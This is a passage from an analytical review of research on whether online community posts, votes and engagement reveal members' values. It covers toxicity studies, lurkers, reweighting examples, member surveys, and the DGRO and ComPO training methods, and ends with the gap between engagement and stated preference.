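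The toxicity studies face the same difficulty, because a toxicity score is mainly a judgement about wording. When Kumar and colleagues checked their results by hand, they found many high-scoring comments in adult communities where posters had invited sexual replies, so they excluded those communities. Kim and Noh warn that a classifier can miss hostility that Korean commenters disguise with abbreviations and coded words, and may wrongly flag sarcasm or reclaimed slurs. Habibi and colleagues note that swear words often cause false alarms, and that moderation can wrongly target people describing their own encounters with racism.

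Some hostile text is automated rather than a person's spontaneous reaction. Kumar and colleagues traced a spike in toxic Reddit comments in August 2020 to an automated campaign against a bot meant to encourage kinder language. A model trained on that month's comments would learn the abuse but not that it was a protest.

People also seem to adjust their behaviour to the community they are in. The typical abusive account in Kumar and colleagues' data commented in 27 communities but was toxic in only 13% of them. This doesn't prove that people were performing for each audience, because topics also differ between communities. But it is a reason not to treat how someone behaves on one forum as a stable trait, let alone as one of their values.

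### People who dislike the tone leave

Members who dislike a forum's tone can stop posting or leave, so the people who write later posts are those who mind it less. In Oswald and colleagues' private forums, people who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely never to post. Among those who did post, those who saw the discussions as toxic posted more. These are correlations, but they suggest that the same atmosphere can keep some members from posting while prompting others to post more.

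The researchers also tried to get quiet members to participate by offering people in two of the forums $2 for each day they commented. This made participation only slightly more equal. Tone wasn't the only reason people stayed quiet. Several participants said they had nothing to add, and some felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussions were.

Moderation doesn't necessarily bring back people who have stopped posting. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) cites research finding that after Reddit banned several toxic communities in 2020, most users, especially the less toxic ones, posted less or stopped, while some formerly toxic users became more active. The paper also presents a mathematical model in which moderators remove toxic posts regardless of their politics. Civil posts then reach more readers. For people in a political minority, many of those extra readers are opponents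 who may respond with hostility, so some of them stop posting. The result assumes that people strongly dislike the other side and that one side is much larger. Under those conditions, a community could end up with politer posts that represent its members less well.

Kim and Noh's data can't rule out that departures made comments on Naver News more hostile, though they seem to count against departures as an important cause. Kim and Noh split monthly changes in hostility into a part due to shifts in how much each activity group wrote and a part due to changes in how hostile each group was. Changes within the groups accounted for almost all of the total. But the groups were defined by activity, as the top 1%, the next 9% and the bottom 40% of commenters, so their membership changed. Only 64% of the top 10% in a given month were still in the top 10% the next month. If a patient heavy commenter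 leaves and a hostile one takes their place, this method counts the difference as a change in behaviour.

Newcomers can change a community's posts too. After the murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, toxic comments surged on the city's Reddit forum, r/Minneapolis. About 26% of the accounts that posted them had never posted there before, according to Kumar and colleagues.

### What reweighting can and cannot correct

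The combined distortion can be large. In a hypothetical forum of 1,000 members, 700 never post, 270 post two comments each, and 30 post 50 comments each. The light posters mock newcomers in 10% of their comments, and the heavy posters do so in 60% of theirs. About 47% of all comments therefore mock newcomers, but only 10% of members approve of the mockery (20 heavy posters, 30 light posters and 50 who never post).

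| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mockery as a share of all comments | (54 + 900) / (540 + 1,500) | 47% |
| Average rate of mockery, with each poster counted equally | (270 × 10% + 30 × 60%) / 300 | 15% |
| Members who approve of the mockery | (20 + 30 + 50) / 1,000 | 10% |

A model that fits this archive would mock newcomers in about 47% of its comments, although nine in ten members don't approve of it. Heavy posters are 3% of members, but they wrote 74% of the text. A developer can correct for this by weighting each of their comments at one twenty-fifth of a light poster's, so that every poster counts equally in the training objective. This lowers the rate to 15%.

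Equal weighting has drawbacks. Two comments are weak evidence of what a light poster thinks, people with several accounts get extra influence, and heavy posters lose influence even though they may include those who know the most about programming.

Reweighting the posts cannot recover the views of the 700 members who wrote nothing. A developer could assume that they would write like the light posters, which gives a rate of 11.5%. This is close to the 10% of members who approve, but only by luck. If 400 of the lurkers approved instead of 50, the archive would be the same, but 45% of members would approve. Even a developer who knew what every poster thought could conclude only that between 5% and 75% of members approve.

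Reweighting doesn't reveal hidden disagreement or irony either. At least two patterns would produce the totals in the example. The 50 posters who approve could have written all the mocking comments, mocking newcomers in 90% of their posts. Or all 30 heavy posters could have mocked equally often, in which case ten people who privately disapproved wrote 300 of the mocking comments. Records of who posted what could show which pattern occurred, but not whether those ten people disapproved or were joking.

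Now suppose 90 light posters who never mock anyone get tired of the tone and leave. Everyone else writes as before, but mockery rises from 47% to 51% of new comments. With each poster counted equally, it rises from 15% to 21%. If the archive still contains posts by people who have left, developers could give those posts extra weight. This would recover some of the missing views, but not those of people who left without ever posting.

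Deleting hostile text is a cruder way of changing the weights. Removing every account that Kumar and colleagues counted as abusive would delete a third of the comments they studied, while removing only the toxic comments would delete less than 1%. Even removing only the toxic comments can change what a community appears to talk about. Habibi and colleagues found that removing toxic political tweets distorted the overall content about as much as removing 4 of 67 topics at random, partly because people discuss some topics in harsher language than others. Rephrasing the toxic tweets with a language model caused less distortion.

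On the invented forum, a developer could delete all 954 mocking comments and train a model that rarely mocks anyone. Many of the 900 members who don't approve of the mockery might prefer that model, but the developer couldn't have learned this from the archive.

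## Can members' values be read from their activity?

An archive can't show what silent or insincere members think, but researchers can ask members what they value and compare the answers with what people post and upvote. Several teams have done this, mostly on Reddit, and found that activity is somewhat informative about what members say they value, but least informative about matters such as safety and the treatment of newcomers.

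### What members say when someone asks

Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2021), in *Making Online Communities 'Better'*, used open questions to ask 212 Reddit users what was best about each forum they belonged to and what they would improve. The researchers split the answers into 1,481 ideas and sorted these into nine categories and 29 subcategories. Almost half the ideas concerned the quality of the content. Some values conflict within one community. Members of a photography forum, for example, may want to welcome beginners but also to hear mainly from experts.

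*What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) reported a later, larger survey, in which 2,769 users answered questions about 2,151 forums. It covered nine values: quality, variety, diversity, trust, engagement, inclusion, size, democracy and safety. Members rated the forum's current state on each value, said whether the forum should focus on it more, less or about as much as now, and ranked the nine by importance. A member could therefore report that a forum had a lot of abuse and ought to have less. The forum's posts would show the abuse, but not the wish for less of it unless someone complained.

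Members disagreed most about safety, defined in the survey as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. On an 11-point scale, their ratings of how safe their forum was differed from the forum's average by 2.67 points, compared with 1.81 for the other values. They agreed more closely on whether safety should improve. The researchers suspect that people who have been harassed see the same forum differently, but they didn't ask members about past harassment. Communities also differed in how important they considered safety, which was the most important value in 171 of them and the least important in 176.

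The wish for more safety was about twice as strong in large communities as in small ones. It averaged 0.22 in those with more than 50,000 contributors and 0.10 in those with fewer than 1,500, on a scale that appears to run from −1 (less focus) to +1 (more focus). Many members of both large and small communities may still have been satisfied. For example, a forum would score 0.22 if 30% of members wanted more focus on safety, 8% wanted less and the rest wanted no change.

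Both moderators and other members wanted more democracy on average, meaning more community say in moderators' decisions, but moderators wanted a smaller increase (0.15, compared with 0.35 among everyone else). The researchers describe this difference as moderators wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic, which is easy to misread as wanting less democracy than they have now. The difference is one more reason not to treat an archive that moderators have shaped as representative of the whole community.

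Surveys have their own weaknesses. Most respondents came through advertisements on Reddit, and the survey collected fewer than three responses per forum on average. He and colleagues also point out that people may change their answers on sensitive subjects to seem more acceptable. Stated values are therefore an imperfect standard to compare activity with, but surveys at least include people who seldom post.

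### How much activity data can predict

Surveys are expensive, so Weld and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could predict the answers from 14 features of each community, none of them taken from the text of posts. The features included the numbers of posts, comments, contributors and subscribers, how much content moderators had removed, and the community's age and general topic.

The researchers gave the model 27 tasks, one for each combination of the nine values and three questions. In each task, the model had to distinguish communities in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. They scored it by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen community from the top quarter above one from the bottom quarter. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

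The average AUC was 0.667, so the model ordered two out of three pairs correctly. That is better than chance, but the task was easier than the one a developer would face, because it left out the middle half of communities.

The model did best where an activity count can nearly answer the question. It predicted members' views of how large their community was with an AUC of 0.936. It did slightly worse than guessing on how safe they thought the community was (0.441) and how important safety was to them (0.391), but better on whether they wanted more safety (0.714).

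The individual scores are uncertain. The researchers tested the model on a fifth of 404 communities, and after they removed the middle half, each task probably had only about 40 left. The two low scores for safety are therefore best read as no better than chance. The survey may also have caused some of the errors. A community needed only three responses to be included, although the researchers' analysis suggested that averages settle at around 15 responses.

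Adding language to these counts explains a good deal more about how members feel. Weld, Pearson and colleagues (2025), in *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences*, surveyed 2,826 users of 281 Reddit forums about their sense of community, including whether they felt at home and could count on others to help. The researchers then tried to explain the answers using the previous 30 days of activity. Basic measures, such as the community's size and how active the respondent was, explained 10% of the variation. Adding the structure of conversations raised this to 16%, while adding the style of the language raised it to 30%. Including everything raised it to 33%.

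Communities that used more words such as "thank" and "help" tended to have a stronger sense of community. Downvotes were not significantly linked with it, and upvotes on replies were linked only with feelings of membership and belonging.

However, someone can agree that "members of this community share the same values" without saying what those values are. Some of the correlations would also make poor instructions for a model. Communities that mentioned women and girls less often had a stronger sense of community. The researchers suggest this may reflect more inclusive language. But about two-thirds of the respondents who gave their gender were men, so the result might instead arise because the survey mostly measured men's sense of belonging. A developer who optimised a model for this correlation could end up with one that avoids mentioning women, which no respondent asked for.

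### What highly upvoted comments have in common

Another approach is to look at what a community rewards. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used 16,000 comments from 80 popular Reddit forums, half from 2016 and half from 2022. Each comment ranked in the top 5% of its forum by upvotes minus downvotes. The researchers gave GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the forum, and asked for up to three keywords that explained the upvotes. Merging similar keywords left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

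GPT-4o most often labelled comments as relatable (48%) or humorous (42%). In comments from 2022, it found humour among the values of every forum except r/legaladvice. Two people checked the labels on 160 comments and found that 77% of the labelled values were present.

GPT-4o's readings weren't neutral, though. It responded that 135 of the community's highly upvoted comments shouldn't have been highly upvoted, most often citing offensive or derogatory language. A list of values drawn up this way may make a community look kinder than its votes do.

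The researchers compared their list with two earlier ones, based on what Reddit users and moderators had said they wanted.

| Survey list | Matched by values from upvoted comments |
|---|---|
| Members' values, main categories | 4 of 9 |
| Members' values, subcategories | 11 of 29 |
| Members' values, subcategories in categories visible in comment text | 11 of 18 |
| Attributes moderators want to encourage | 14 of 21 |

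Goyal and colleagues regard this as close agreement. They argue that most of the missing values can't be seen in a comment. For instance, nobody can tell that a comment supports a newcomer without knowing that the other person is new. They also found values that the surveys had missed, and suggest using the method to supplement surveys.

This is reasonable for a tool that gives moderators a first impression of what their community rewards, but it is much weaker as evidence that activity reveals values. The researchers raised the score from 11 of 29 to 11 of 18 by excluding values that can't be seen in comment text, and then explained the remaining seven misses in the same way. If every miss can be explained this way, none can count against the method. The misses included "Creating a Safe Environment" and "Supporting Newcomers" from the moderators' list, which may be the two that matter most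 for the beginner whose loop never stops.

The comparison was also between lists for Reddit as a whole, and nobody checked whether the values extracted from a particular forum matched those its members stated. A method could produce a sensible general list, with quality, engagement and accuracy on it, and still be wrong about most individual communities.

Goyal and colleagues then tested whether communities upvote prosocial comments, using existing models that score how supportive, agreeable and polite a comment is. Among forums with statistically significant results, more prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in 76.3% of forums in 2016 and 82% in 2022 (45 of 59 and 41 of 50, judging by the reported counts). Exceptions included r/aww, a forum for cute pictures, where prosocial comments did much better in 2016. Yet prosociality was the attribute moderators most often said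 they wanted to encourage.

The researchers conclude that the usual measures of good behaviour are too narrow, since communities also value wit, nostalgia and criticism. They have a point, because a forum that upvotes a good joke over a polite thank-you isn't necessarily hostile, and fewer people may see the thank-you if it comes at the end of a long thread. But the result is equally consistent with members rewarding things they wouldn't choose as a standard for their community, and votes alone can't distinguish these explanations.

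Votes don't seem to favour abuse in general. In *The Language of Approval* (2025), Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan studied 11 million Reddit posts, adjusting for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the community. Toxicity lowered the odds of a high score by about 5%. Posts with many questions had about 30% lower odds, and newcomers had about 6% lower odds than established members, so a beginner asking for help is at a disadvantage on both counts. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affected both a post's wording and its score.

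The researchers explain that they studied votes because surveys "may reflect aspirations rather than realized behavioral patterns". That is a drawback for predicting votes, but members' aspirations are a large part of what someone needs to know to serve a community. Even predicting votes is hard. *VASTU* (2026) treats upvotes as the sign of what a community values and reports that language models struggle to recognise those values.

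### Whose values does a post express?

Reading values from the text itself is also difficult because readers disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people label 5,211 posts from X using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of 19 basic human values. Everyone who labelled the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

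Across the dataset, people's agreement with one another was low, and their agreement with an off-the-shelf language model was even lower. The researchers then built a model that learned each reader's way of labelling from a few examples. People agreed with its predictions more than with other people's labels. This is useful for sorting a reader's feed, but the model predicts what the reader sees in a post, and the researchers did not ask the people who wrote the posts what they valued.

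*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) applied an earlier, ten-value version of Schwartz's list to 11,616 Reddit forums. One classifier estimated whether a post was relevant to a value, and another whether the post was for or against it. The distinction matters because people often discuss what they oppose. Forums about police brutality and bad neighbours were among those where conformity came up most. Tradition came up often on r/atheism and r/religion, and the second classifier found a negative attitude to it on both.

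When the researchers compared some of their results with surveys, they found that tradition came up more often in forums for US states with more conservatives (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious people (0.63). These correlations used only relevance, so they show that people in such states discuss tradition more, not that they approve of it more.

The match disappeared when the researchers compared all ten values across 32 countries. The average correlation between values estimated from Reddit and values from questionnaires was −0.03. The classifiers may still have read the forums correctly, since a country's Reddit users may differ from the people who answered the questionnaires. Borenstein and colleagues mention this possibility and warn against using online behaviour as a direct proxy for values offline.

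### Why predicting opinions isn't enough

The best evidence for reading a community from its posts comes from an older experiment, *CommunityLM*. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) made two imitation models by fine-tuning copies of GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019. They trained one on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and the other on the same number by Republicans, inferring each user's party from the politicians the user followed.

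The researchers compared the models with an April 2020 survey that asked 3,080 American adults how warmly they felt towards 16 public figures and 14 groups. They used only tweets from before the survey. For each name, they had both models complete a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and software scored each completion as positive, neutral or negative. They then checked whether the party whose model was more positive about a name had also rated it higher in the survey.

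| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| Scoring real tweets that contain the surname or group name | 93% |
| GPT-3 Curie, told to answer as a Democrat or Republican | 93% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 models, best prompt | 97% |

The models got about 29 of the 30 names right, and their one consistent mistake was "White people". This shows that posts can reveal where two groups' sympathies differ. But each answer was a choice between two parties, so a model could be right about which party liked someone more and still be far off about how much. The same models scored only 85% with a differently worded prompt.

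Fine-tuning did little better than searching the tweets, which got 28 names right. About two-thirds of the tweets the models wrote for the best prompt also appeared in their training data, so the models were partly retrieving existing tweets. Jiang and colleagues call their method an entry point to a community's perspective and "no substitute for deeper engagement". *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) presents the method as a way to probe partisan worldviews, but describes the original results instead of repeating the test.

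A group's average can also be accurate when the estimates for individuals are poor. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) linked 1,129 survey respondents to their Twitter accounts. They judged the respondents' views on Donald Trump, masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines from their tweets and compared these judgments with the respondents' survey answers.

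The researchers almost never recognised from their tweets people who had given neutral answers in the survey. Even excluding neutral answers, around 30% of the people whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey. The researchers had sampled similar numbers of people with each view, so the 30% isn't an error rate for Twitter as a whole. Some people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, but two surveys of the same person agreed much more often than a survey and a tweet did, whatever the time between them.

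Some tweets expressed a real feeling but were a poor guide to the person's view. Many parents complained about how exhausting it was to teach their children at home, yet supported the lockdowns that made it necessary. Reading their complaints as opposition to the lockdowns would misrepresent their views.

Correctly predicting someone's opinion doesn't identify their values, because different values can lead to the same opinion. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 90% of the programming forum's members think beginners should post their code. Some may want to protect the time of people who answer questions, while others may want beginners to learn how to isolate a problem. The two groups would want different replies to a beginner whose employer doesn't allow the code to be shared. Members who care most about answerers' time might close the question. Those who care about learning might help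 the beginner write a short example that has the same fault. A model that has learned only the shared opinion has no basis for choosing between these replies.

None of these studies measured what members would endorse on reflection. Half the respondents to the 2022 survey by Weld and colleagues finished it in about eight minutes. Nobody asked members whether they still considered their forum safe after hearing what others had experienced there, or whether they still wanted more democracy after learning how much work it would create for volunteer moderators. Some might have changed their answers, and others might have kept them for better reasons.

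## Does training on votes and acceptance come closer to endorsement?

Plain imitation gives every post in an archive the same weight, regardless of what other members thought of it. Developers could instead train a model on the replies a community accepts. This could reflect the preferences of some members who never write, since upvoting a reply takes less effort than writing one. The evidence so far suggests that this training moves a model somewhat from what members post towards what they reward, but what they reward can still differ from what they would endorse.

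### Learning from accepted replies

Gerard and Volkova designed Density-Guided Response Optimization (DGRO) for communities where nobody has labelled which replies are better. It has five steps.

1. Collect replies that the community has accepted. The signs of acceptance depend on the platform. On Reddit they were upvotes and the depth of the discussion under a comment, and on Twitter they were replies and retweets.
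2. Use an existing model to convert each reply, and the context it answered, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. For a new context, find the 150 past contexts with the closest embeddings and take the accepted replies to them.
4. Score each candidate reply by how densely those accepted replies cluster around it.
5. Pair a high-scoring candidate with a lower-scoring one, and train the model to prefer the high-scoring one.

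The score is a kernel density estimate. If e(y) is the embedding of candidate reply y, and e₁ to e₁₅₀ are the embeddings of the accepted replies to the contexts nearest to x, then

density(y | x) = (1/150) Σⱼ exp(−‖e(y) − eⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖e(y) − eⱼ‖ is the distance between two embeddings, and σ controls how quickly an accepted reply's influence fades with distance. The researchers set σ using the median distance between embeddings. They use the logarithm of the density, which gives the same ranking.

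Suppose the programming forum had only three threads like the one about the endless loop, and the accepted replies were two jokes at the beginner's expense and one patient explanation. A new joke lies 1σ from each old joke and 3σ from the explanation, so its density is (0.61 + 0.61 + 0.01)/3, or 0.41. A new explanation lies 1σ from the old one and 3σ from each joke, so its density is 0.21. DGRO therefore ranks the joke as the better reply.

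This density is a smoothed version of q(y | x), the share of the archive's replies that read y, except that it counts only accepted replies. So what the method adds to imitation depends on how strictly it defines acceptance. If every reply that moderators left in place counts as accepted, almost the whole archive qualifies.

Training on pairs can also exaggerate a majority habit. A model that imitated the three threads would make jokes in about two-thirds of its replies. DGRO would mark the joke as better every time it compared a joke with an explanation, which could raise the share of jokes further.

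The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of replies. If y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the other one, the penalty is

loss = −log s(β log [p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the same model before this stage, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The function s converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes y⁺ more probable relative to y⁻. The formula does not depend on where the preference came from, so training works the same way whether members chose y⁺ after a long discussion or y⁺ merely resembles a popular joke.

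### How well density predicts votes

To test whether density tracks preferences, Gerard and Volkova used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit. A comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other in its pair but still got a higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). Timing matters because earlier comments tend to collect more votes just by being visible longer.

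For seven of these forums, the researchers predicted that the reply with the higher density would be preferred. They also tried estimating density from a random sample of the forum's replies, regardless of context. For comparison, they used a supervised model trained on the vote-based labels.

| Forum | Density, ignoring context | Density in similar contexts | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
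| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Density in similar contexts averaged 0.64 and the supervised model 0.72, so density achieved about two-thirds of the supervised model's gain over guessing. It also tended to be more accurate when one reply had far more votes than the other. Because density uses no labels, this result is useful for communities without labelled data.

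The test is weak evidence about endorsement because the "preferences" in the dataset are upvotes. The researchers also estimated density from a pool of both winning and losing replies. The test therefore shows that replies resembling what people usually write in similar threads tend to get more votes, but not that accepted replies are a better guide to members' preferences than all replies are.

The Stanford dataset's creators add that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one. They intended the labels to reflect helpfulness and chose forums where they expected people to value helpful answers. On a forum where people vote mainly for wit, the same procedure would produce labels that reflect wit.

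### Whether the trained models improved

Gerard and Volkova then trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, for three eating-disorder support communities and for communities on the Russial social network VKontakte that document a conflict. Three commercial language models judged its replies against those of other models. DGRO beat plain fine-tuning on the community's text in 53.8% of comparisons for the Reddit community, 56.9% for Twitter, 57.6% for specialised forums and 55.3% for VKontakte. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 58.8% for the Reddit community.

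This is a small improvement, since two equally good methods would each win half the time. DGRO won much more often against an off-the-shelf assistant, 72% to 81% of the time.

The judges scored relevance and authenticity. Authenticity meant consistency with the community's typical tone, framing and way of interacting, so replies were still scored partly on resemblance. Experts in the relevant fields also compared replies for 200 examples using the same two criteria, and the language models agreed with the majority of experts 78% of the time. The study doesn't report asking members whether they would want a model that replied this way.

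Sometimes the more authentic reply may well be the better one. When someone wrote that they were about to binge, the fine-tuned model mostly repeated that it was sorry. The DGRO model acknowledged the person's progress and suggested pausing to consider what they needed. Members of a support community might endorse that reply.

DGRO can fail when no candidate is good. In a discussion of whether pharmacies could safely make their own version of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, one candidate asked whether there was a shortage and the other defined the keto diet. DGRO ranked the irrelevant definition higher. When every candidate is far from anything the community has accepted, the ranking may be little more than noise, but training still treats it as a preference.

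### When the researchers would not use it

Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance isn't "normative endorsement or consent", and they do not consider DGRO suitable as a general-purpose method or for a whole platform, where it could entrench dominant norms and reward coordinated vote manipulation. They would use it only for analysis unless there were explicit governance, the community's consent and a way to seek redress.

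They think it best suits large, stable communities with established norms and "values aligned with deployment objectives". For communities that are small, polarised, changing quickly or harmful, they say explicit human supervision is still necessary. They also want people to be able to give feedback and, where feasible, opt out. For mental health forums, they would consult the people affected before deploying anything.

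These conditions exclude many of the communities that would find the method most useful, possibly including some in the study. The condition about values is also circular if the aim is to find out what members value. A developer has to know that a community's values suit the purpose before training on its acceptance signals, and can't learn that from the signals themselves.

### Telling the model which community is voting

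Votes seem to contain information about particular communities that plain imitation misses. For *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 Reddit forums on science, finance, history, politics and gender. They used the same timing rule as the Stanford dataset and required the preferred comment to have at least twice as many upvotes. They trained a version of Llama-2 on these pairs with DPO, putting the forum's name in front of each question.

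The main judge was GPT-4, which predicted which reply would get more upvotes in the forum. The model given the forum's name beat one trained on the same votes without the name in 55% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the topic. It also beat a model fine-tuned on preferred answers, with the forum's name but without the pairs, in 56% to 65%. When the model was given a different forum's name, its replies won only 41% to 48% of comparisons against those it wrote with the correct name.

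In most topics, adding the community's name to plain fine-tuning made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to learn something about each community from comparing preferred and rejected replies that it does not learn from the preferred replies alone. This is the best evidence here that training on votes differs usefully from imitation.

People also preferred the model that knew the forum's name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history forums were mixed. But these judges were also predicting upvotes, and only about 58% of them used the forum at least occasionally. Those who weren't already part of it spent five to ten minutes browsing posts and noting which comments had the most upvotes.

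*VASTU* supports the view that votes reflect local tastes. It tested how well models could distinguish the top 5% of comments by score from the bottom 70%, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit forums. The best model, trained separately on each forum, achieved an average AUC of 0.74. Commercial models that relied on instructions reached at most 0.62, and with simple instructions they missed more than 80% of the highly upvoted comments. They tended to miss in-jokes, casual humour and personal experience. Ranking comments from least to most toxic did slightly worse than guessing (0.45).

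A developer who wants replies that members will upvote has good reason to train on their votes. But members may upvote an in-joke with one another in mind, and a beginner may not understand it. Goyal and colleagues found that members also tend not to upvote the prosocial comments that moderators want to encourage.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that adding up votes treats a community as if its members all wanted the same thing. Suppose 60 members upvote the joke about the endless loop and 30 upvote the explanation. The dataset records the joke as the preferred reply, and the 30 members who wanted the explanation have no further influence. The researchers warn that models trained this way could marginalise such members and reinforce echo chambers.

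### How ranking and earlier votes shape acceptance

People can vote only on what they see, and platforms decide what they see first. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded what 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year. The volunteers were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. They cast 73% of their votes on posts without first opening the post or its comments. Votes on comments are probably better informed, because the text is usually visible. About half the volunteers voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions, so votes also leave out much of what members who rarely vote think.

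Top posts might get more attention because they are better, or because they are at the top. To separate the two explanations, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place reduced the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40%. The move didn't significantly change how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was. Few participants said that position had influenced them.

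Earlier votes can influence later ones too. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. Users tended to correct artificial negative ratings, so the effect was mostly upward.

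Chan and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing vote counts had no significant effect. They suggest that the counts did little to distinguish between the posts because all of them were already popular. Their participants were also choosing what to read, whereas Muchnik and colleagues measured votes.

A lucky early vote can therefore turn one of two equally good replies into the "preferred" one. The timing rule in the Stanford data reduces the advantage of being early, but it can't remove this herding. Luck should largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a consistent advantage will not. For example, a joke that takes two seconds to read may get its first votes sooner in every thread than an explanation that takes two minutes.

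### When people engage with things they don't want

The gap between engagement and preference is easiest to see on a platform that ranks posts by predicting what people will do. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for two minutes or more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets the algorithm chose with what users said they wanted.

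In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

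| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the most recent ones. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people wanted, mainly where it favoured angry and partisan material. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

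An upvote is usually more deliberate than lingering on a tweet, and a personal feed isn't a community. But Gerard and Volkova used replies and retweets as signals of acceptance on Twitter, two of the behaviours that Twitter's algorithm predicted. A reply may be a rebuke, and people sometimes share a post to condemn it. Training on such signals could therefore teach a model to provoke a community while the model appears to be learning that community's norms.

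*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied the same problem with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to browse a mock feed of eight posts. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

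This doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. Their criterion was also easy to meet. A person counted as having a gap if they engaged with a type of low-quality post and gave it one coin or less. An even split would be 1.25 coins each, so giving one coin is weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid it.

Each participant then chose one of three fictional users, described the values that should guide that person's news feed, and built a feed from 15 posts. These feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than random feeds did, and their top posts came from more trustworthy sources. Participants mostly wanted balance and accuracy, and some accepted duller posts to get them.

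Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a social media company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy and educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. People may therefore need some factual knowledge before their sincerely stated values can guide their choices.

### The case for trusting behaviour

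Asking people what they want also has problems, such as the temptation to give answers that make them look good. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this temptation by using coins instead of direct questions and by having participants design feeds for someone else. They concede that this may have made the answers a less accurate reflection of how people think about their own feeds.

Asking people what they endorse also takes effort. Nobody can rate every post they see, and Milli and colleagues couldn't rule out that answering questions about 20 tweets had tired their participants. Some people have no settled preference or can't put theirs into words. Kumar and colleagues note that Reddit users rarely explain their votes, and argue that a model trained on votes can learn tastes that members would struggle to describe. In a community of people with eating disorders, asking members to judge harmful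 replies might distress them.

Asking users about their general values once is much less work for them than asking about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used a questionnaire about people's values to re-rank tweets from their own Twitter feeds. This approach relies on a model to recognise which tweets express each value, and readers often disagree about that.

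What people say they want isn't necessarily good for a community either. Milli and colleagues used participants' answers to build a third timeline from the same 20 or so tweets. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers used low hostility to break ties between tweets people wanted equally, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

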